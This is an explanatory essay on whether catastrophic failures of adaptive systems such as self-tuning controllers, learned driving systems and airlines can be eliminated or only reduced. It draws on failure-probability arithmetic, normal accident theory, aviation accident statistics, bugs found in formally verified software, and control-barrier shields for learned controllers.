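# Can rare catastrophic failures of adaptive systems be eliminated, or only reduced?

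## What do "eliminate", "reduce" and "adaptive" mean here?

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to experience. The term covers machines, such as a controller that adjusts its own settings, and organisations that learn from their mistakes. Such systems work well nearly all the time. Most of their failures are small, but a few are catastrophic, such as an aircraft breaking up in the air or a driverless car killing a pedestrian. Safety engineers, control theorists, accident researchers and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can rule out these catastrophic failures or only make them rarer.

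Whether a failure can be eliminated or only reduced matters most when a system is heavily used. People can use the system as often as they like without risking the failure only if its probability is exactly zero. Even a tiny probability makes the failure likely over enough uses, so an event that one user would not meet in a thousand lifetimes may happen every day somewhere among a billion users.

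A self-tuning flight controller is perhaps the simplest adaptive system of interest. An ordinary autopilot moves the control surfaces according to fixed numbers, called gains, which set how strongly it reacts to a given deviation from course. A self-tuning controller estimates in flight how the aircraft is responding and adjusts the gains, since gains that work in thick air at low speed may be badly wrong in thin air at high speed. Its engineers choose the rule for adjusting the gains, but the resulting values depend on the flight.

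A learned driving system has far more freedom. Its developers train a model on examples of driving, and the car's behavior then depends on many numerical weights that no programmer wrote. The developers can retrain the model on what its cars have encountered on the road. An airline is adaptive too if it revises procedures such as checklists after investigators find the cause of an accident. In that case people do the adapting, and they may take months.

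In each of these cases a change that removes one failure can introduce another. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) counts every modification of a system in service as further development, with the same opportunities for new mistakes. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying airliners, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aeroplane should at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. A self-tuning controller modifies itself throughout the flight, so its safety assessment has to cover every setting the controller might reach.

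### Failure, exposure and the tail

Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. The system may have broken its specification, or the specification may have described the job badly. The second case matters for learned models, which can do exactly what their training rewarded and still fail. The cause of a failure is called a fault, and it can lie dormant for years until an unusual input activates it. A failure mode is one distinct way of failing. For example, a flight controller may set its gains too high and oscillate, or too low and respond too late.

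The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as a flight hour, a mile or a request. Exposure is the total use over which a failure could occur.

Definitions of "catastrophic" vary by industry. The FAA applies the word to failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Avižienis and colleagues apply it to failures whose harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of the service, or too great to compare with it. The worst cases under both definitions cause harm that nobody can undo or make good, and that is the sense that matters for a system that learns. In this sense, a crash is catastrophic but a cancelled flight is not, however much money the airline loses.

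The tail of a distribution of situations is its rare, extreme end. A tail is heavy when the rare cases together carry a large share of the total risk. Road driving is the usual example in machine learning. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) mentions stop signs printed on shirts or held upside down by a traffic officer. Testing the ordinary cases deals with most of the risk when the tail is light, but when it is heavy, the same testing can cover almost all of the use and still leave much of the risk.

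Engineers try to limit rare catastrophic failures by stating operating conditions, the range of situations for which they designed and tested the system. Someone must then keep the system within that range. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that older practice relied on human judgment for this, such as a pilot's decision not to fly into extreme weather. A driverless car has to recognise the limits itself and do something acceptably safe when a sudden change pushes it past them.

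The link between failure rate and exposure is a short piece of arithmetic. Let p be the probability of failure in a single use. The chance of getting through that use safely is 1 − p, and if the uses are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Hence

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a system performs a billion actions a day (n), each with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing (p), the expected number of failures is n × p, or one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, because the chance of none, (1 − p)^n, is roughly 0.37. Over a week, the chance of at least one exceeds 99.9%. To hold the chance of any failure in a year to 1%, the operator would need a failure probability of about one in 36 trillion per action.

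*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) applies the same formula to three hypothetical products. The first is the emergency shut-down system of a nuclear plant, called on twice a year for 30 years. The second is a flight-critical system in a fleet of 400 airliners, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years. The third is a critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. The paper's results, converted to the chance of at least one failure over the product's life, are as follows.

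| Product in Bertolino and Strigini | Uses over its life | Failure probability of 1 in a billion per use | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shut-down system | 60 | 0.000006% | 0.0006% | 6% |
| Airliner system | 3.6 million | 0.4% | 30% | near 100% |
| Car system | 3 billion | 95% | near 100% | near 100% |

A failure probability that would satisfy almost anyone for a reactor is far too high for an airliner, and one that is very good for an airliner makes a failure somewhere among the cars almost certain.

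The formula rests on two assumptions that real systems can break. One is that failures are independent. Koopman and Widen describe an incident in which a concert overloaded the mobile network, and a group of robotaxis on an unrelated street lost communications and stopped together. When failures share a cause, their expected number is still n × p, but they cluster, so more days have no failures and some days have many.

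The formula also assumes that p is constant, but adaptation can lower or raise it. Suppose that a system has one failure on average in its first year, that use stays level, and that the failure rate halves every year. The expected number of failures over all future time is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the chance of never failing is about 14%. If the rate stayed constant, that chance would approach zero over time. A rate that falls fast enough for long enough can therefore preserve some chance that the system never fails, even though the risk is above zero in every year.

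### Four claims that "eliminated" can make

Strictly, eliminating a failure means bringing its probability to zero under stated assumptions. Reducing it means making it rarer or less harmful while its probability stays above zero. The risk that remains after all the safeguards is the residual risk. In practice, people use "eliminated" for at least four different claims.

An engineer may use "eliminate" to mean that a failure has been proved impossible. The proof shows that no sequence of events in a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings leads to the failure, so its probability within that description is exactly zero. Bertolino and Strigini add the usual caution that even a correct proof concerns an abstract object, such as program code compared with a formal list of requirements, and cannot guarantee how a physical computer running the code will behave.

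The claim may instead be that the actual product contains no fault that could cause the failure. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that fault-free software has zero probability of failure over any length of operation. But an assessor can never be certain that a particular program is fault-free, and can at most hold a degree of belief that it is, called the probability of perfection. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) use this probability only for extremely simple components that engineers have analysed at length.

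In a third use, the word means only that the failure has never happened, or has not happened since the last repair. This is the weakest of the four claims, and probably the most common in ordinary speech. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use has about a 90% chance of not occurring in 100,000 uses. Strigini and Povyakalo note that it is hard to show by experiment that an unlikely event nobody has seen is actually impossible. If the system has adapted in the meantime, part of its failure record also comes from an earlier version.

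Finally, "eliminated" can mean rarer than an agreed threshold. The best-known threshold is in aviation, where the FAA requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". This means that nobody expects it to occur during the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, and that its probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

That number comes from a simple calculation made in the 1960s. The British aviation authority, then certifying Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, so it asked that accidents from all such causes together stay below one per ten million flight hours. It then assumed that at most a hundred different system failures could destroy an aeroplane, and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is one per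 billion flight hours.

The FAA has kept the figure because safety in service has been acceptable, but it does not treat the figure as a target for the accident rate. Meeting the figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and in general no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability.

Much apparent disagreement comes from mixing up these claims. Bertolino and Strigini described two camps in the assessment of critical software. The "statistical" camp wants a failure rate estimated from realistic testing, while the "perfectionist" camp wants convincing evidence, from inspections and proofs, that the software has no defects. Each can find the other's evidence irrelevant, because a low failure rate does not show that software is free of defects, and a careful inspection does not produce a failure rate.

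Strigini and Povyakalo show how much the verbal and numerical versions of the rule can differ. If an assessor is 90% confident that a piece of flight software has no fault capable of causing a catastrophe, that confidence alone would satisfy the verbal rule that such failures be "not anticipated". The numerical version sets a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, which critics have forcefully argued nobody can demonstrate statistically. So one engineer can say that the software meets the standard and another that no one could ever show that it does, without contradicting each other. The 90% confidence also doesn't settle whether the aircraft should fly. If the software did have such a fault, with a 1% chance of disaster per flight, a fleet of the size in Bertolino and Strigini's example would probably lose an aircraft on its first day of full service.

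The word "safe" is ambiguous in the same way. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, which sounds like elimination, yet they count a system as dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. ISO 26262, a widely used standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk". According to Koopman and Widen, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise have mainly promoted a comparison of overall risk with that of human drivers. A company's cars can be safer than human drivers by that measure and still fail as one robotaxi did when it struck a pedestrian, stopped, then lost track of her and dragged her to the side of the road. The company is referring to overall risk, while its critics are objecting to a kind of failure that they think should never happen.

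### One failure mode or all of them

Even eliminating a risk entirely usually means eliminating only one named failure mode. If the hundred ways of destroying an aeroplane in the Concorde calculation were equally likely, proving one of them impossible would reduce the total risk by a hundredth. The proof would not cover any failure mode missing from the list. Eliminating all catastrophic failure would require either a complete list or an argument that does not depend on having one.

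Car makers have mostly dealt with hazards one at a time. They identify the hazards, then analyse and reduce each one until none poses an unreasonable risk by itself, at which point they deem the vehicle safe. Koopman and Widen remark that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the remaining risks, whereas UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends it.

Another weakness of addressing failure modes one at a time is that they interact. A robotaxi that stops when it meets a situation it cannot handle lowers the risk of a crash, but it may also block a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74. No one definitively traced an injury to these cases, but the cars' own crash statistics would not have recorded the risk created by the delays.

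Proofs and enforced limits can sometimes rule out a particular failure, but this is not the same as ruling out all catastrophic failures. Disputes about prevention concern how much of the real world the assumptions behind these proofs and limits cover, and whether a sufficiently complex system will always be able to fail in some other way.

People disagree about measurement for a different reason. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, observes that engineers build safety-critical software to a quality at which they expect no failures in operation and no faults to surface in checks after construction. They therefore cannot judge a safety standard by how much it reduces the number of failures or faults. As a system gets better, its record provides less evidence of whether it has improved.

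Rare failures also give an adaptive system little to learn from. A controller that destroys its aircraft can't adjust its gains afterwards, though the airline can still rewrite its procedures. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that rules written after a catastrophe make a repeat less likely, but such rules can't prevent the first one. Researchers therefore disagree about how far a system can prepare for such failures by learning from near misses, simulations and other people's accidents, and how much it can learn only by failing.

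## Why do some accident researchers think complex systems must sometimes fail?

The best-known argument that some accidents are unavoidable comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling". He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into such systems, however rarely they happen.

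A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, for example, a fault can travel backwards. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault halfway along will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A system is tightly coupled when its steps follow quickly in a fixed order and nobody can pause the process or substitute something else. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher.

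### How small failures combine

In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail, so engineers add safeguards such as alarms and backups. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way no designer foresaw and defeat the safeguards. The system is too complex for the operators to tell what is happening, and so tightly coupled that the failure spreads before they can work it out.

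The argument depends on how quickly combinations of parts multiply as a system grows. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Engineers can test every part but not every combination. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer explains that a billion-to-one coincidence becomes almost inevitable in a system with billions of opportunities for one. The same arithmetic applies to a system that performs a billion actions a day.

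As Downer retells Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. Backup valves should have taken over, but they were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then malfunctioned, and its indicator light gave the wrong reading. Perrow counts four failures, any one of which the plant could easily have handled. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators cut back the high-pressure injection of water, as they had been trained to do, which made the accident worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

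Each added safeguard is another part that can fail and interact with the rest, so adding more is not an easy remedy. Adding one part to a system of 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs of parts that could interact. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) give an example that supports Perrow, although they think he is too pessimistic overall. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

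A backup can also make people overconfident. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-rings to seal a joint in its booster rocket. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second ring to hold if the first failed (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). But the first ring's failure caused the second to fail too.

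Perrow concluded that if a technology could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, and trying harder cannot prevent an eventual accident, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it so that its parts interact less and failures spread more slowly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he later came to believe that nuclear plants could be made safer than he had thought.

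Even if accidents are inevitable, catastrophes may not be. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands, and Perrow reports a US government count of 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None were, because a catastrophe also requires other conditions, such as an unfavorable wind and many people nearby who have not been warned. Resilience engineering tries to limit the damage from failures that nobody prevented, so that fewer accidents become catastrophes.

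### Organisations that seldom fail

Perrow also thought that tight coupling requires central control, while complexity requires local control. In a tightly coupled system the response must be immediate, and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when small faults combine in an odd way, only the operators on the spot can make sense of them. He doubted that an organisation could have both kinds of control.

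A group of researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, believed they had found organisations that reliably avoided catastrophic failures. They developed high-reliability theory from studies of US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. Ordinary organisations learn by trial and error, but the group was interested in those where, in a phrase from *Organizing for Reliability*, "the first error was the last trial".

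On a carrier, the Navy's chain of command runs daily operations, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. At least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. The researchers concluded that in a crisis, decisions move to whoever knows the job best. With the organisational theorist Karl Weick, they also described the habits of mind behind these organisations' good records. Their people worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line operations.

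Their evidence is weaker than it first appears. Roberts classed an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation could meet this standard. If a disaster is possible every second, there are 86,400 opportunities for one each day, so an organisation with a fatal accident every day would qualify. They recommend comparing accident rates instead, and note that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

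The researchers also picked organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common, which cannot show that the shared habits caused the records. Leveson and colleagues add that these organisations had unusual advantages, including stable and well-understood technology. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences. Air traffic control is also loosely coupled by design, since controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. These cases therefore do little to refute Perrow, who never claimed that loosely coupled systems must have accidents.

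In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the two theories by asking which better explained the accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, which had enormous resources and strong reasons to avoid accidents. According to Perrow, who developed one of the two theories, Sagan found the other, high-reliability theory, inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations frequently failed to learn from their accidents or drew lessons that made things worse. Sagan attributed this partly to the limits of what people can understand under uncertainty and partly to groups protecting their own interests.

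Sagan's work is a serious objection to the idea that experience reliably makes organisations safer. But Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and that the near misses Sagan describes could be read as evidence of either luck or robust defences. A near miss shows that particular safeguards failed, but not how close the others came to failing.

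### Vague concepts and safety as control

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised normal accident theory for applying to few accidents and offering little help in preventing them. He also argued that people can dispute whether any given accident was "normal". Perrow largely accepts that the theory applies to few accidents. He does not count Challenger, Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as normal accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Downer, who defends the theory, replies that a small class of unavoidable accidents is still important. His reply is fair, but a theory that covers so few accidents is a poor guide to how often disasters will happen.

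Perrow's vagueness is harder to excuse. He placed whole industries on a chart of complexity and coupling, and admitted in a footnote that he may have inferred some positions from how often the industries had accidents. If he did, those positions cannot predict accident rates, because he based them on those rates. Leveson and colleagues find that the chart predicts badly anyway. It puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner despite their low accident rates, and ranks mining fairly low although mining has historically been very dangerous. The researchers also object to giving every system in an industry the same rating, since engineers can build nuclear plants with quite different degrees of coupling.

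Their main criticism is that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers treat accidents as the result of something breaking, and so confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software was programmed to treat such a signal as touchdown, so it shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though every part had met its specification.

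Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a control problem. Engineers first identify the conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then work out who or what enforces each condition, from software up to a regulator, and what feedback the enforcer needs. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls. Accidents often begin when this model no longer matches reality, as when the lander's software registered a landing that had not happened. The controls can also weaken over the years, for example under deadline pressure, until a small deviation can cause a disaster.

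This approach weakens the argument that complexity makes accidents inevitable. Perrow is right that backups add complexity, but engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one or remove unnecessary connections between parts. Leveson and colleagues' best example of sustained success is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that aims only to keep submarines from flooding and to help them recover if they do. In the programme's 45 years, the Navy had lost no submarine through a failure of hull integrity, though it had suffered other losses. That record is impressive, but it covers only one failure mode and doesn't prove that such a failure is impossible.

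Perrow's remaining disagreement with his critics is smaller than their rhetoric suggests. He also recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs, and says that many industries have moved that way. But such designs are often less efficient, and he doubts that companies under competitive pressure will pay for them.

### Reasonable beliefs that are wrong

A control analysis is only as good as the analysts' understanding of the system. Downer argues that this understanding can be wrong even when everyone has done their job properly. He uses the term "epistemic accident" for a failure caused by a false belief that experts had good reason to hold before the event.

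His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels bounded by straps, which were supposed to stop cracks from spreading. The design could tolerate a crack of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that no crack could grow from undetectable to that length between inspections. They had not realised that tiny cracks around a row of rivets could suddenly join into one long crack. This happened under a particular combination of manufacturing flaws, rivet layout and salt air, which the tests had never reproduced.

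Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, traces the difficulty of eliminating failures to the limits of testing. A test has to resemble the real world in every respect that matters, but a potentially infinite number of things could matter, and testers can control only some of them. They use their existing theories to choose which ones. If the theory behind a design is wrong, the same theory may shape the test that should have exposed the error. Another test could check the first, but it would rest on its own assumptions, so no procedure can guarantee that every important assumption is true.

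Downer also applies the idea to the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011. A tsunami overwhelmed the plant's flood defences, which engineers had built for the largest wave that seismologists thought possible at the time. Regulators had assessed the defences using models based on the same assumption. Downer concedes that seismologists' understanding had arguably advanced by 2011, which weakens the example if operators have a duty to rebuild as science changes. The Aloha case is also disputed, because US investigators criticised the airline's maintenance and the airline replied that it had followed the rules.

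Perrow's normal accidents require an unlucky combination of familiar faults, so the same one will probably never recur, and investigators learn little from it beyond the fact that such combinations occur. An epistemic accident, by contrast, can come from a single false belief. It can happen again in every system built on that belief until someone corrects it, but engineers can learn from the accident which belief to correct. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience to draw on.

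The central argument is that if even well-founded beliefs can be false, some accidents will come from false beliefs. I find no gap in this argument as far as it goes.

 

The argument does not establish how often this will happen, though, or that any particular aircraft or reactor must fail. Downer accepts that people can make accidents much rarer, but denies that any amount of intelligence or hard work will "solve" them.

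### How airliners became safe

Modern airliners seem to contradict him. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, notes that testing a single critical part for the required billion hours would take over 114,000 years, so engineers calculate reliability instead. If each of two independent parts has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. But two parts that share a weakness are not independent, and no test can establish that they share none. By this reasoning, nobody should be able to build or certify such a reliable machine, yet airliners in service are about as reliable as the calculations predict.

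Downer argues that airliners are safe because of experience with earlier aircraft, not because of the calculations. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of what engineers learned from an old airliner still applies to a new one. He calls this "design stability". The industry also investigates failures in service and uses the lessons in its designs, which he calls "recursive practice". Airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft for many hours, which exposes hidden errors, sometimes through crashes. Today's airliners are therefore safe partly because of lessons from earlier crashes in which people died.

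The nuclear industry cannot learn from failures as aviation has. Reactors are too few and too varied to produce enough experience, and a single accident can cost more than a trillion dollars. Society would not tolerate the series of meltdowns needed to reveal engineers' mistakes. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) extends this conclusion to other technologies whose failures people would not tolerate, and argues that aviation's success should make us doubt claims of similar reliability elsewhere.

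The same reasoning counts against systems that change quickly, because each change makes some of the earlier experience less relevant.

### What the airline record supports

Airlines have the longest and best-documented record for judging these claims. IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. The figures vary a great deal from year to year because there are so few accidents. Two crashes, of Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for over 77% of the deaths in 2025.

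The trend over several years is more informative. IATA reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025, a fall in the rate of more than a third. Comparisons over a longer period are necessarily rough, but the British safety requirements drawn up for Concorde in the 1960s started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. If an average flight now lasts two hours, the current fatal accident rate is about one per 11 million hours, roughly a tenth of the Concorde figure.

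Perrow's forecast has not come true. He wrote that the expansion of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". In 2021–2025 the world averaged six fatal accidents of any size a year, and few killed close to the hundreds of people he meant by "catastrophic".

In 2001, the French human-factors researcher René Amalberti made the more moderate claim that very safe systems reach a plateau, where further effort brings little improvement. The fall since 2012–2016 is evidence against a plateau at the level airlines had reached by then. It is not conclusive, because the later period contains only about 31 fatal accidents, and chance alone could easily change such a count by a fifth. A plateau at a lower level also remains possible.

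Regional differences in accident rates suggest that much of the world could still make flying safer. Over 2021–2025, African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights, while North Asian airlines had 0.18. Some lessons from accidents are also not reaching the people who need them. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019–2023 in line with their international obligations, and only 19% in Africa.

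None of this refutes the narrower claim that some accidents are unavoidable. Perrow thought most air crashes were preventable, so the total could fall a long way while the rate of normal accidents stayed the same. IATA's figures do not separate normal accidents from preventable ones. But to show that accidents must continue for ever, he would need a reason why their rate cannot fall below some level above zero. The possibility of unforeseen combinations is not such a reason, and neither is the possibility of false beliefs, since engineers can correct those they discover. New designs may keep introducing errors, but how fast they do so is an empirical question that neither theory settles.

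The record supports very slow progress much better than it supports a fixed limit. The fatal accident rate fell by about 5% a year between the two periods. If that decline continued and traffic stayed at its 2025 level, it would take about 37 years for the expected number of fatal airline accidents to fall below one a year.

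## Can a proof or an enforced constraint rule a failure out?

The surest way to prevent a failure is to remove whatever makes it possible. The pesticide plant at Bhopal stored tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, in tanks. The chemical was only an intermediate product, and a process that used it up as fast as it was made would have needed no large tank. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, whose slogan was "what you don't have, can't leak", built an approach to plant design on this idea.

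Perrow's argument about unforeseen combinations of faults doesn't apply once a hazard has been removed, because no combination of faults can release a chemical that isn't in the plant. But engineers can't remove a hazard that is essential to what the system does, such as flight in an airliner. Removing a hazard can also move the risk elsewhere, for example when a plant that stores less of a chemical needs more deliveries by road.

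When the hazard can't be removed, an interlock can physically prevent the system from entering a dangerous state. The Therac-20, a radiotherapy machine, had hardware interlocks that stopped its beam from firing at the wrong setting. Its successor, the Therac-25, relied on software instead, and between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses. Investigators later found one of the same software errors in the Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses. An interlock can still fail if a switch sticks or a technician bypasses it, but it is simple enough for engineers to examine thoroughly.

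### What a proof covers

Formal verification tries to rule out failures in software, as an interlock does in a machine. Engineers first write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. They then construct a proof that the program meets it, and a second program, the proof checker, confirms each step. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, far too many to test. A proof can cover all of them because it is based on the program's structure rather than on running the program.

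The proof also depends on things that nobody has proved, which engineers call the trusted computing base. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, list them as the specification, the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware on which the program runs. If any of these is wrong, the system can fail even though the proof is correct.

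Within those limits, verified software has done well against determined attackers. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, professional hackers attacked real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann (2026) reports that the verified components, including seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood the attacks.

### Where verified software breaks

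Two studies looked for bugs in verified software and recorded whether each bug was in the part covered by the proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

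Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. The researchers found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. Two more bugs arose because the description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions that the processor could not represent, and the next program in the chain caught the error.

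The researchers had found bugs in every other compiler's middle stage, which rewrites code to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's after about six processor-years of testing. Csmith did not generate programs with text strings or decimal arithmetic, so the results provide little evidence about how compilers handle them. The test is still the clearest comparison available of proved and unproved code, because CompCert contains both kinds and the researchers ran the same tests on them.

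Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers.

| Part of the system | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors. The bugs they found elsewhere were often mundane. Verdi's connecting code assumed that a user's request would always arrive in one piece, so one that arrived in two could crash the server. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make the tools approve incorrect programs.

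Three research prototypes are a small sample, but later cases mostly fit the pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a version of the widely used compression library zlib that was written and verified in the proof language Lean. The program itself had no memory errors in 105 million runs (the count quoted on jmason.ie, 2026). The two bugs found were in code the proofs did not cover, and one was in the software that runs every Lean program.

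*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries. One vulnerability caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code, and verification missed the other four for some other reason.

Even a proof checker can be wrong. In July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. According to Openwall (2026), it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid, and a second, independent checker accepted it too. A user traced the error within three days. Lean's creator expects more such cases because AI systems are good at finding these bugs.

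These cases support a limited claim that failures can be eliminated. Engineers can make a specific kind of error extremely hard to find in the verified part of a program, which testing alone has rarely achieved. They can also extend the proof when a bug appears at the boundary of the verified code, as CompCert's main developer did after the Csmith results. But users depend on the whole system, and the code connecting its parts can still crash a server.

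### Putting a learner inside fixed limits

A learned system is harder to verify than a compiler, because nobody wrote its rules and they may change as it learns. One solution is to instead verify a simpler component called a shield. The shield checks each action the learner proposes against a model of the system's surroundings and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

The shield has to block more than the actions that would cause an immediate collision, because a car that hasn't hit anything may already be too close to an obstacle to stop in time. The engineers therefore work out the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, and the shield blocks any action that would take the system outside that set. If a robot has a limited number of positions and moves, a computer can find the set by working backwards from the collisions.

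For systems that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a number h, calculated from the current state x, that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. In every safe state, at least one available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. When h is large, the system may approach the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at h = 0 the system may not get any closer. If the shield allows only actions that meet the condition, then h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

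Consider a car travelling at 24 metres per second (86 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, with brakes that can slow it by 6 m/s every second. At speed v it needs v²/12 metres to stop, which is 48 metres at this speed. If d is the distance to the lorry, a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/12,

the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the car accelerates at a rate u, which is negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/6). Setting α to 0.5 per second and rearranging the condition gives the shield's rule:

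u ≤ 6(0.5h/v − 1).

| Distance to the lorry at 24 m/s | h | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 144 m | 96 m | Acceleration of up to 6 m/s² |
| 96 m | 48 m | Steady speed, but no acceleration |
| 60 m | 12 m | Braking at 4.5 m/s² or harder |
| 48 m | 0 m | Full braking at 6 m/s² |

Full braking keeps h constant, so the car always has at least one permitted action. The car will not hit the lorry whatever the learner proposes and however often its developers retrain it, because the proof does not depend on how the learner makes its choices. This is a great advantage for an adaptive system, whose safety assessment would otherwise have to cover every form the learner might take.

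The guarantee depends on the model, and fairly small errors can void it. If the lorry comes into view at 60 metres on a wet road, where the brakes can manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 72 metres to stop. The shield still calculates a margin of 12 metres, but the car hits the lorry at nearly 10 m/s even with full braking from the first instant. On a dry road, a half-second delay before the brakes respond would use up the whole margin, as would a sensor that overestimates the distance by 12 metres. If the lorry comes into view at only 40 metres, the car starts outside the safe set and the guarantee does not apply.

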